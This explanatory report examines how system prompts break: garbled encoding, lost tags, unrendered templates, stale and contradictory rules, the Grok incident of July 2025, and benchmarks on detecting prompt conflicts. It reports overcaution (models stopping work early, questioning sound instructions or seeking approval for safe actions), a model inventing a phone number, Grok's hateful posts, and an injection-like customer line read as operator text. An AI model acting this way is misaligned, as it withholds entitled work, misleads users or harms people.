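Language models can produce invalid bytes too. In OpenAI's models since GPT-2, and in Qwen and Llama 3, a single token may hold only part of a character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any model with such tokens can generate invalid UTF-8. Software can also garble valid output if it decodes each token as it arrives instead of waiting for the rest of the character. Several programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug. SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, crashed on all 100 emoji tasks in the paper's test until a new version worked with bytes instead of characters.

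Small models may be more prone to invalid output. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small multilingual model whose general skill at predicting text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, while learning to write valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion. Damaged output becomes a system-prompt fault when software stores it and inserts it into a later system prompt. If Café Orrin keeps a model-written summary of each customer's last conversation, a � in the summary will appear in the next prompt.

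### Unusual tokens, typing errors and replaced characters

Garbling also changes how a model's software divides the prompt into tokens. Most models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common strings end up as one token while rare ones stay in pieces. When "€50" is garbled into "â‚¬50", it grows from five bytes to nine in UTF-8 and becomes a much rarer string, so it will usually need more tokens.

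Unusual tokens, typing errors and corrupted encoding are easy to confuse, but they leave the model with different amounts of information:

| Change | Example | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tokens | "refund" split into "r", "efu" and "nd" | Every character is correct |
| Typing error | "refudn" | Most characters are correct |
| Replaced characters | "â‚¬50" or "�50" | The euro sign is recoverable in the first and lost in the second |

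Language models keep most of their performance when text is split into unusual tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models correctly spelled text from 20 benchmarks, split at random into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every character was its own token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

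Those models had all been through instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, wrote nonsense such as "Yoou" and "haviin" when they received single-character tokens. The base version of Llama could still repeat an oddly split word correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as the instruction-trained version (92.0%), but neither could reliably distinguish an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the words and perceive spelling mistakes, but the base model imitates the mistakes while the instruction-trained one answers fluently anyway. In a smaller experiment, this fluency depended on training with clear markers between the user's turn and the reply. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2 through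 its training and also found that it coped much better with unusual tokens after instruction training. An answer in perfect English from Café Orrin's assistant is therefore no evidence that its prompt arrived intact.

Typing errors are more harmful because they remove information. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typos on real keyboard layouts in 12 languages and tested 18 open models. Performance was fairly robust when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Qwen's scores barely changed with one typo per ten words. Maths scores fell more. With four typos per ten words, the instruction-trained Gemma models dropped from about 48 to 33. Larger models lost less. At the lowest typo rate, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%.

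Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that instruction training did not make models more robust. The results are compatible because a model can learn to reply fluently to text it detects as misspelled without getting better at recovering the information a typo removed.

Neither study tested garbled system prompts. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left numbers and task instructions clean, which are the parts that matter most in a sentence about refund limits. They found that at seven typos per ten words, a small Gemma model scored 38.8 in maths with realistic typos and 12.0 with random ones, perhaps because it had seen realistic typos in training. Garbling such as "Ã©" is common on the web, so models may have learned to read it too. This is an inference, and it does not apply to �.

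Corrupted encoding also affects some languages much more than others. An English prompt loses only its currency signs, dashes, curly quotation marks and accented names, whereas a Russian or Bengali prompt becomes entirely unreadable. Typos also lower models' scores more in some of these languages. At one typo per ten words, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 5.6% in English.

Japanese typing errors can resemble character corruption because typists often pick the wrong character for the right sound. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), these same-sound mistakes lowered average accuracy by only 0.004, from a baseline of 0.609, while replacing characters with unintended ones lowered it substantially. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean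 typing errors leave a distinct pattern in the internal activity of small open models, which a simple classifier can detect. A model's internal activity may therefore indicate damaged input even when its reply doesn't mention it.

### When a boundary goes missing

Markup can break while every character stays correct. Many system prompts use tags to show where one kind of text ends and another begins. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, recommends them because they make a model less likely to apply one section's instruction to another. Suppose Café Orrin's software places a customer's email between two tags and follows it with a rule. If the closing tag disappears, the model receives this:

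```
<customer_email>
My machine leaks and I want my money back.
Approve a refund only after seeing a photo of the fault.
```

The last line is the shop's rule, but it now looks like part of the email. A model that treats quoted material as information rather than instructions may ignore the rule. If the opening tag is missing instead, the email can look like instructions, and a line such as "Send every reply to my husband from now on" would appear to come from the shop. A closing tag placed too early has the same effect on the text after it.

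A parser would apply a fixed rule to the missing tag, but a model can also use the meaning of the text. Customers rarely demand photos of their own broken machines, so a capable model might well recognise that the shop wrote the last line. A neutral sentence like "Refunds take ten days" has fewer clues about who wrote it. No study cited here tests the effect of removing a closing tag from a system prompt.

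Markdown is a common format for prompts, and its code blocks are especially fragile because the same mark, a line of three backticks, opens and closes them. If a sample reply inside a block contains its own block, the inner mark can end the outer block early. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how well nine models handle this when writing text. In the main test, 38.0% of the complete responses had the right content but faulty boundaries. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because many of the prompts were designed to provoke the error and the count includes properly closed blocks whose marks could have collided. When the outer block used tildes instead of backticks, the share of correct boundaries rose from 7.2% to 37.0%. The models did well with JSON, whose opening and closing braces differ. These errors occur in output, but like invalid bytes, they can enter a system prompt through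 stored notes and summaries.

Template failures cause different problems in JSON. If a JSON sample written for an f-string is never rendered, the prompt contains `{{"action": "refund"}}`, and the model may copy the doubled braces into its output, which the shop's software would then reject. Software can also paste a whole object where one value belongs, so that the prompt allows refunds of up to `{"amount": 5000, "currency": "EUR"}`. Payment systems often count in cents, so a model that assumes the amount is in euros would read a €50 limit as €5,000. JavaScript's default conversion to text is worse, because it replaces the object with `[object Object]` and loses the amount.

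Losing line breaks can merge headings, rules and examples. In Markdown, a heading runs to the end of its line, so a prompt that starts with a heading and loses all its line breaks becomes one long heading. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples before a multiple-choice question and tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 to 29.4 points on three small open models and 45.6 points on GPT-4o. A line break was one of the best choices. These gaps overstate the usual risk, since GPT-4o averaged 69.3 across all the separators but scored 33.0 with the worst. It helped to state in the prompt which separator was used.

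Extra whitespace at the end of a prompt can reduce performance even more. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming problems varied from 0% to 34.15% when spaces, tabs or line breaks were added to the end of the problems. That model had to continue directly from the altered text. A marker and a user's message normally follow a system prompt, so trailing whitespace there should matter less.

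### Two line breaks in Nanbeige4.2-3B

Open models come with a chat template, which arranges the system prompt, the list of tools and the user's messages into the single text that the model reads. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the template for Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in 2026, contains a default system prompt in Chinese for using tools. If an operator supplies any system prompt, the template discards the default without warning. The default tells the model to ask the user when a request lacks a required value, so an operator who writes "You are an assistant with MCP tools" unknowingly removes that instruction.

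With the template's default system prompt, the model produced clean single tool calls. With an operator's system prompt, responses that needed several calls came out malformed. Halloran then supplied the default's exact wording as the operator's prompt, and the calls were still malformed. The only remaining difference was two line breaks, which the template adds after an operator's prompt but not after its own. Halloran infers that the model's training on tools used only the version without these line breaks. The fix keeps the default and inserts the operator's text after it.

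The paper doesn't isolate how much this fix improved the model. The repaired version completed three of ten file-handling tasks and the original completed none, but an unrelated bug prevented the original from loading. Even after the repairs, the model passed only one of 30 tests that needed several calls to the same function. The two line breaks therefore explain why identical wording gave different results, but only part of the model's difficulty with multiple calls. Halloran also cites a separate report that, about a quarter of the time, the model put a stray space in the tag that opens a tool call, which prevented other software from recognising the call.

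### Format sensitivity in recent models

Newer and larger models often tolerate format changes well, at least when the prompt is intact. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. Each model's accuracy varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points across the three conditions.

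In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) ran a test closer to system prompts, giving Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models between 10 and 160 rules, written as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. No model followed every rule once there were 80, whatever the format, and only one of the Qwen models reliably did better with a particular format (plain text). Format mattered far more when models had to find facts in very long documents. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst formats. Losing some Markdown headings from a one-page prompt will probably have little effect, but the same loss in a long product manual could be serious.

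There are exceptions even among strong models. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 was tested on a legal task where about half the correct answers were "yes". It answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions when the prompt included worked examples, and to 45.5% with a simpler prompt. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) converted one set of instructions for writing bids from prose to nested tags, and the number of satisfactory answers fell from 23 to 15 out of 31. The tags displayed the client's name prominently, and the model more often began by restating what the client wanted instead of answering. Chance may explain some of the drop because the sample was small, but the result suggests that correct markup can also shift a model's attention.

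Some apparent format sensitivity comes from the software that reads the answer. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four older open models in five formats. The gap between a model's best and worst format averaged 2.4 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Phi-4's gap came mostly from how it presented its answers. When the prompt demanded bare JSON, the model put its answer in a code block 85.3% of the time, and the scoring program usually couldn't read it. Asking for structured output can also make the answers themselves worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that such requests substantially reduced the quality of open models' reasoning and writing, but had little or no effect on most recent closed models.

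## Leftover text and contradictory fragments

A system prompt can also fail when every character is correct and every tag is closed. Café Orrin's assistant might receive these three lines among many others:

```
You may approve refunds of up to €50 without asking a manager.
Customers may return any machine until 31 January.
Send every refund request to a manager.
```

The first line comes from the support team's template. The second is last winter's returns rule, which someone should have deleted in February. The third comes from the shared policy that the lawyers maintain. Each line was a genuine instruction when somebody wrote it, and still reads like one. Nothing in the prompt shows that the returns rule is out of date. The first and third lines contradict each other, but a reader will notice only by comparing them, and in a long prompt they may be hundreds of lines apart.

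### How old and conflicting rules get in

Contradictions often build up through small edits. Pan (2026), in *Conflicting Instructions in System Prompts*, sketches an example in which four engineers on two teams change a product's prompt eleven times in six months. Each change is sensible by itself, but by the end the assistant sometimes answers in one line and sometimes in five paragraphs, and it occasionally refuses questions it used to answer. The software raises no error because nothing in it is broken. The example isn't a record of one company, but it fits Café Orrin, where the support team and the lawyers never read each other's text.

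Feature switches make contradictions harder to see because the complete prompt may not exist in any file. Suppose Café Orrin's software adds one block of text for members, another for business customers and another during the winter sale. Each block may work well alone but contradict another. Ten independent switches can produce 1,024 different prompts, and a developer who tests only the usual one will miss a conflict that appears only when a business customer writes during the sale.

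An old block can return when someone restores last month's file to undo an unrelated mistake, or when a switch goes back to its default after an update. Developers also deliberately keep old text when they change models, because nobody remembers which lines still matter. Leftover text includes lines written to correct an older model's habits, even if those lines were never wrong. OpenAI advises developers who move to GPT-5.5 to start afresh with the smallest prompt that does the job. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* adds that shorter prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than long procedural instructions.

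### The Grok incident of July 2025

The best-documented case of old instructions reaching a live system is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot. The update unexpectedly added a set of instructions that xAI had retired, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

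xAI's staff saw bad replies on the morning of July 8 and ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a text to find which parts cause an effect. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as telling it like it is and unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech.

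CBS News reported that Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and made an antisemitic remark about her surname. Asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. When users pointed out that it had the wrong person, Grok admitted this several times but kept making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" and later described this as satire. NPR found what appears to be the video shown in the screenshot on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods.

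Two of the three blamed lines ask for things many operators would want, matching a customer's tone and writing like a human, and a reviewer could read both without objecting. They caused harm when the post above was extremist, because matching its tone then meant joining in. A test with friendly posts would probably have passed. Café Orrin's old returns rule likewise causes no trouble until a customer asks to return something.

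xAI took several days to give this explanation. On July 8 the company wrote about blocking hate speech and improving its training. Musk then said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, and later, in a post quoted by PC Gamer, blamed "a system prompt regression". The detailed account followed late on Friday, July 11. Grok's own explanation, generated after xAI's staff deleted its posts praising Hitler, was of no use because it attributed them to an earlier version of the model.

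*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a rival explanation, a public change over the July 4 weekend in which xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok's worst posts came on July 8, which fits the 16-hour window better than a change made days earlier. But the two lines are similar, and the newer one could have strengthened the older one if both were in the prompt. xAI reported its ablations without publishing any results, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. Outsiders also can't check how old the blamed text was, because, as Willison noticed, its line about political correctness does not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI had published.

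Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame a prompt, since a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism. He was writing about the earlier public change, but his objection applies equally to the leftover text. Most plausibly, the old instructions set off the behavior and Grok's training did too little to limit it. The incident is therefore good evidence that a deployed model will act on retired instructions as if they were current, but we can't infer much from it about how badly another model would behave with the same lines.

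### What Arbiter found in three coding agents

Grok's operator traced the fault back from bad replies. *Arbiter*, the analysis for which Mason wrote a program to reconstruct Gemini CLI's prompt, instead looks for faults in a prompt's text before they cause problems. Mason published it in March 2026 and corrected it in October. It covers the prompts of Claude Code (1,490 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines).

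Mason applied the more systematic of the two methods only to Claude Code. Mason divided its prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand with the topics or tools it covered and whether it was a command, a prohibition, advice or information. Five rules defined the kinds of interference to look for between pairs of blocks, such as one block requiring what another forbids. Checking every pairing against every rule would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 comparisons. Most blocks are unrelated, so a filter kept only pairs with a shared topic or the right combination of commands and prohibitions, which left 100 to 200.

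This produced 21 patterns:

| Pattern | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | One section requires the to-do list tool, TodoWrite, at all times; the instructions for saving code changes forbid it |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places, in slightly different words |
| Ambiguous priority | 2 | General advice to run steps in parallel sits alongside a fixed order for saving changes |
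| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while a general rule bans changing files from the command line |

All four direct contradictions concern TodoWrite, and Mason rates them critical, the grade for faults certain to cause incorrect behavior. That rating may be too strong, because people usually write an exception as a general rule followed by a narrower prohibition, and a model could well read these instructions that way. The overlaps are harmless today because the copies agree, but the copies will contradict each other when someone edits one and forgets the rest.

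According to Mason, a program could catch 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model, by comparing the blocks' topics and checking commands against prohibitions. The exception is the conflict between planning mode and the command-line rule, because detecting it requires inferring that two separate restrictions together leave no permitted way to edit a file. The figure depends on a person labelling the blocks first, after which a program can easily compare "TodoWrite, required" with "TodoWrite, forbidden". In Mason's system, only the checks for priority words and word-for-word repetition ran as ordinary code. The 21 patterns also served as both the reference answers and the result, and no second person labelled the prompt, so nobody knows how many faults the method missed.

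The second method had no fixed rules. Mason gave each prompt to a series of language models and told them to note anything interesting. He also gave each model the findings of the earlier ones and told it to explore elsewhere. Ten models produced 116 findings on Claude Code, two produced 15 on Codex CLI, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI. The total cost was $0.27, excluding one model that ran on a subscription.

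Two findings on Gemini CLI show how separately written modules can conflict. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the model to compress it into a summary with fixed fields, which becomes the model's only memory of the conversation. Another module lets users save preferences, but the summary has no field for them, so compression discards them even though each module works as its developers intended. In the second finding, the model can't follow two modules' instructions in a task with several tool calls, because one requires a sentence of explanation before every call while the other limits output to fewer than three lines and bans narrating tool use.

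The Google bug report that Mason cites as independent confirmation of the memory fault concerned an infinite loop in the compression software. Google fixed the loop, and the review of the fix did not mention saved preferences. This confirms that compression had problems, but not that users lost their preferences. Mason also built Gemini CLI's prompt with every feature switched on, so some of the conflicts may never occur in the prompt a model receives in actual use.

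The October correction did not change the measurements, but it withdrew three statements about the method. Mason had written that each search ended only after three models in a row voted to stop. That was true only for Claude Code, and the other two searches ended at the first such vote. On Claude Code the seventh model found 20 new things after the sixth had found five, so stopping early can miss a lot. The first version also listed human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. No human verdicts on individual findings exist, and the models could not confirm each other's findings because the instructions told them not to repeat any. The third statement, that different models find different kinds of fault, is now a hypothesis, because any model told to avoid earlier findings would produce different ones.

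That makes the 21 labelled patterns firmer evidence than the 152 findings from the open-ended search. Even those patterns describe only text, because Mason did not run the agents to see whether a contradiction changed what they did. The closest behavioral evidence Mason cites is a study by Gloaguen and colleagues of the instruction files that developers keep alongside their code. Files written by a language model lowered agents' success rates and raised costs by 20% to 23%. But those files contained unnecessary requirements, which are a milder fault than two rules that can't both be followed.

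### Which rule wins

Models learn in training to give an operator's instructions more weight than a user's, but that ranking can't determine which of Café Orrin's refund rules to follow, because both come from the operator. The table shows how a model would respond to a customer who asks for €30 back under different ways of choosing between the rules.

| What decides | Result for the €30 refund |
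|---|---|
| Position | The manager decides if the later rule wins, the assistant if the earlier one does |
| Specificity | The assistant approves it, because "up to €50" is narrower than "every refund request" |
| Emphasis | The manager decides if the lawyers wrote "ALWAYS" in capitals |
| Caution | The manager decides, because a late refund is easier to put right than a mistaken one |
| Apparent purpose | The assistant approves it unless the customer mentions a burn, because the second rule belongs to a safety policy |

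Each of these is defensible, but they lead to different answers. Relying on position is the most fragile, because reordering the blocks would reverse the shop's policy without changing its wording. Following the apparent purpose comes closest to what a sensible employee would do, but it depends on clues in the surrounding text, which are lost if the software inserts the lawyers' sentence without the safety rules around it. A model may also compromise, for instance by approving the refund and then telling the customer that a manager will confirm it.

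There is little evidence about which of these criteria models actually use. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested instructions in two places, the prompt and the descriptions inside a schema, which is the form a model fills in when it has to give structured output. Instructions in the schema sometimes overrode the prompt, so an operator who reads only the system prompt may miss the instruction the model follows. The Grok incident suggests that specificity can matter too. According to xAI, concrete directions about tone prevailed over the chatbot's broader values, perhaps because directions about wording apply to every reply, while a model has to recognize when a general value is relevant.

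OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* warns that contradictory prompts hurt GPT-5 more than models that do not reason first, because GPT-5 puts effort into trying to reconcile the rules, while another model would pick one at random. The guide's example is a medical booking assistant with two incompatible rules, one against scheduling anyone without consent and one telling it to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI also warns that more reasoning effort can lead GPT-5.5 to overthink and give worse answers if instructions conflict, so a developer who responds to poor answers by turning up the reasoning setting could make them worse.

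Newer models are more likely to respond to such faults by stopping. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file, a set of instructions that the model loads for a particular kind of job, can make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early. It also describes the model as better at following instructions than its predecessors and more sensitive to text in skill files. These traits probably contribute to the pauses, since a model that follows every line closely has more trouble with a line that should not be there. OpenAI recommends auditing the files and stating explicitly which source has priority.

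Repeating an instruction can change a model's behavior even when the copies agree. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends giving each rule once, because repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for plainly safe actions. Repetition in effect adds emphasis, so the 13 overlaps in Claude Code's prompt might affect behavior before anyone edits a copy, though Mason did not test that. On a sample of OpenAI's own coding tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41% to 66%. Those prompts also had fewer examples and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to removing duplicates alone. None of these pages gives measurements for contradictions specifically.

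### Twenty rules at once

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured how rules interfere with each other. They wrote 22 simple instructions that a program can check, such as "output valid JSON", "use at most 50 words" and "write everything in lowercase". They gave three models random sets of one to twenty of these instructions, mainly with requests for advice. They tested 30 sets of each size, with ten requests per set. The table shows the average share of the instructions that each model followed. The last column shows the change, in percentage points, when another model first rewrote the instructions, averaged over sets of eight to twenty.

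| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% | +11.0 |

The fall looks worse than it is because some of the instructions contradict each other. For example, an answer can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150. Anand and Chattaraj list 15 impossible pairs, nine of which involve JSON. Their list implies that even a perfect model could follow at most 16 to 18 of any twenty instructions, depending on which two were left out of the draw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed about twelve and GPT-5-mini four.

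In the other 216 pairs, it was possible to follow both instructions. To find conflicts among these pairs, Anand and Chattaraj compared how often a model followed both instructions with how often it would do so if the instructions did not affect each other. For example, when given each instruction alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exactly three numbered citations 90% of the time and named at least two sources 85% of the time. Without interference, it should do both about 77% of the time (0.90 × 0.85), but it did both only 5% of the time. It also never wrote exactly five bullet points and a section listing assumptions in the same response, although it could have put three bullets in the answer and two under the assumptions.

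By this test, 26 of the 216 pairs (12%) conflicted for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact share is doubtful because the paper's 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes its own estimate. Anand and Chattaraj put more weight on the pattern, which was similar across models, though the correlations were weak (0.23 to 0.28). Before the experiment, they predicted that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, a figure the result reaches only if the impossible pairs are counted too.

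In one response to eight conflicting instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote valid JSON but broke four of the other instructions. JSON ruled out two of them, a closing "Summary:" line and a heading for assumptions. The model could still have followed the other two by keeping the first line short and the text in lowercase. The choice of JSON seems to have decided everything after it, which doesn't match any priority a person would write down.

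But conflicts explain less of the collapse than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but by far the steepest decline, which an appendix attributes to the accumulation of instructions. The model would probably also do badly on a long prompt with no contradictions, consistent with Eliav's finding that no model followed every rule once there were 80.

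The rewriting step used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to group the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped and, wherever two conflicted, add a note on which to follow. It never removed an instruction. GPT-5-mini gained 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself lost 1.2, which was within the range of chance. Results were similar when more models were tested with twenty instructions: Claude Haiku gained 9.0 points, Gemini Flash-Lite 7.0, GPT-5-nano 6.0 and GPT-5.5 4.0, while Gemini Pro lost 1.0 and Claude Opus lost 2.0. This additional test was run only once, and part of the relationship between starting score and gain is expected because a model that starts low has more room to improve.

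"Weaker" here means weaker on this test. On programming tasks with twenty instructions, GPT-5-mini (44.3%) nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 (44.7%) and beat Gemini 2.5 Flash (34.4%). The gains were smaller than Anand and Chattaraj had predicted. Even after rewriting, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of twenty instructions.

Sorting the instructions by category without rewording them barely affected GPT-5-mini, which went from 20.4% to 21.4% in this comparison, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.7% to 50.1%. Order must therefore matter a good deal to Claude, which was otherwise the best at following the instructions. If the same holds for system prompts, Café Orrin could change its assistant's behavior just by moving the lawyers' block. That is a guess, since rules about format and length differ from rules about money, and all three main models are now several generations old.

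Rewriting the prompt would not reveal which refund rule the shop wants, because the rewriting model would have to choose between the manager and the €50 limit with no more information than the assistant has. But the choice would at least be recorded in a note that both the support team and the lawyers could read and correct.

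## Noticing a fault and saying so

Suppose a customer asks Café Orrin's assistant for €30 back when the system prompt reads "refunds of up to {{refund_limit}}". The assistant replies, "I'll pass this to a manager." That is a good answer, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed that its limit was missing or simply sends every refund request to a manager.

Recognition means identifying the fault, disclosure means telling someone about it, and correct handling means giving a reply that is safe despite it. Any of these can occur without the other two:

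| What the assistant does | Recognition | Disclosure | Correct handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund to a manager, as it does with every refund | No | No | Yes |
| Reasons that its limit is missing, then sends the refund to a manager without saying why | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasons that its limit is missing, then assumes €100 and approves the refund | Yes | No | No |
| Tells the customer that its limit is missing, then assumes €100 and approves the refund | Yes | Yes | No |
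| Approves the refund above a stock footer saying that its settings may be incomplete | No | Yes | No |

Researchers have seen faulty input rejected even when the model did not recognise the fault. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026), which tests software that turns written commands into rules for a robot's movements, includes 100 contradictory commands. Llama 3.1-8B explicitly recognised the contradiction in 45 of them, but the software's acceptance check blocked 96. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems with no possible answer. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten of these, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid versions, and every time it cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand.

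A model can also notice a fault without saying so. In the StateAlign study, Qwen3-8B decided to ask for a phone number but then made one up. If the final reply doesn't mention the fault, a researcher who reads only that reply can't tell whether the model noticed it. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a study of agents whose sources disagree, therefore scores noticing and reporting separately. One judge looks for the conflict in everything the agent wrote before its final answer, including its reasoning, and another looks for it in the answer itself.

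### Placeholders that belong in the prompt

A model that treated every pair of braces as a fault would be a nuisance, because some operators put placeholders in their prompts deliberately. In the table, the first prompt is faulty and the next two are sound. The last comes from an invented stationery company named {{blank}}.

| Text in the prompt | Where the placeholder stands | Does the sentence need a value now? |
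|---|---|---|
| You are the support assistant for `{{company_name}}`. | In a statement about the model's own job | Yes |
| Begin every email template with "Hi `{{first_name}}`,". | In text for the model to copy | No, the mailing software fills it in later |
| Write templates in Jinja2, for example: `Total: {{ price }}` | In a code example | No |
| You are the support assistant for `{{blank}}`, founded in Leeds in 2014. | In a statement about the model's own job | Yes, and the odd text supplies it |

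No study cited here tests models on examples like these, so the following is inferred from how templates work. Position is usually the best clue to whether a placeholder is a fault. A statement about whom the model works for, or what it may approve, has to be complete before the conversation starts, whereas a placeholder inside quotation marks or a code block can be filled in later. The model can also check whether it can carry out the instruction exactly as written. The email assistant can, because the operator asked for a template that starts with `{{first_name}}`, but the support assistant in the first row can't say whom it works for.

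The other slots in the prompt give weaker evidence. If today's date and the assistant's name are filled in, the template was evidently rendered, and a leftover `{{refund_limit}}` probably had no value. But a placeholder left in on purpose can also survive rendering, so a filled-in date is little evidence that `{{first_name}}` is a mistake. If every slot is unfilled, including the date and the assistant's name, the template was probably never rendered.

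The stationery company's name fails all these checks. Only outside information, such as the same name in a web address or a list of products, can show that it is real. The case is rare but useful as a test, because a model that recognises faults only by how they look will mistake the name for one.

A more ordinary test puts both kinds of placeholder in one prompt: "You write email templates for {{company_name}}. Begin each one with 'Hi {{first_name}},'." A model should treat the first as missing information and copy the second unchanged. Optimize Smart's rule, which treats any value with double braces as unavailable, would get the second one wrong, as would a check that stops the request when it finds stray braces. The renderer can make the same mistake before the prompt reaches the model. By default, Jinja replaces an undefined `{{first_name}}` with a blank, even if the placeholder was intended,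 and the model is then told to begin every email with "Hi ,".

### ConInstruct: asking for conflicts and watching for them

Contradictions are easier to study because researchers can plant them in ordinary requests. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models could find contradictions when asked to and, separately, what they did when given only the request.

The benchmark starts with 100 seed instructions for tasks such as sending an email or planning a trip. GPT-4o added requirements for content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style to each one, then generated new requirements that contradicted them. In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and rewrote doubtful conflicts, such as one between "brief" and a range of 150 to 200 words. Adding one conflicting requirement at a time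 to the end of an instruction produced 864 versions with a single conflict each. Because the annotators removed the ambiguous cases, the benchmark gives little evidence about how models handle a general rule followed by an exception, which can look like a contradiction without being one.

For the detection test, He and colleagues mixed faulty instructions with sound ones in roughly equal numbers and asked 18 models whether each contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that were right) with recall (the share of real conflicts that it caught):

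F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average F1 of 87.3%, second to DeepSeek-R1 at 91.5%, and GPT-4o scored 84.9%. On a set that is half faulty, a model that always answered "yes" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 67%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about the same, at 67.1%. Judging by its scores on the nine types of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have caught nearly every conflict but also raised 26 false alarms on the 100 sound instructions.

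The models showed much less of that ability when nobody asked about conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models in this part of the study, alerted the user in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and announcing its own solution in 9%. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and 64% with five or six.

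He and colleagues then added a prompt telling four models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked needlessly about a sound instruction, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
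| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the four models asked unnecessary questions. A prompt can therefore easily get models to disclose faults, but a shop would soon remove it if its assistant questioned a quarter or more of the shop's sound instructions.

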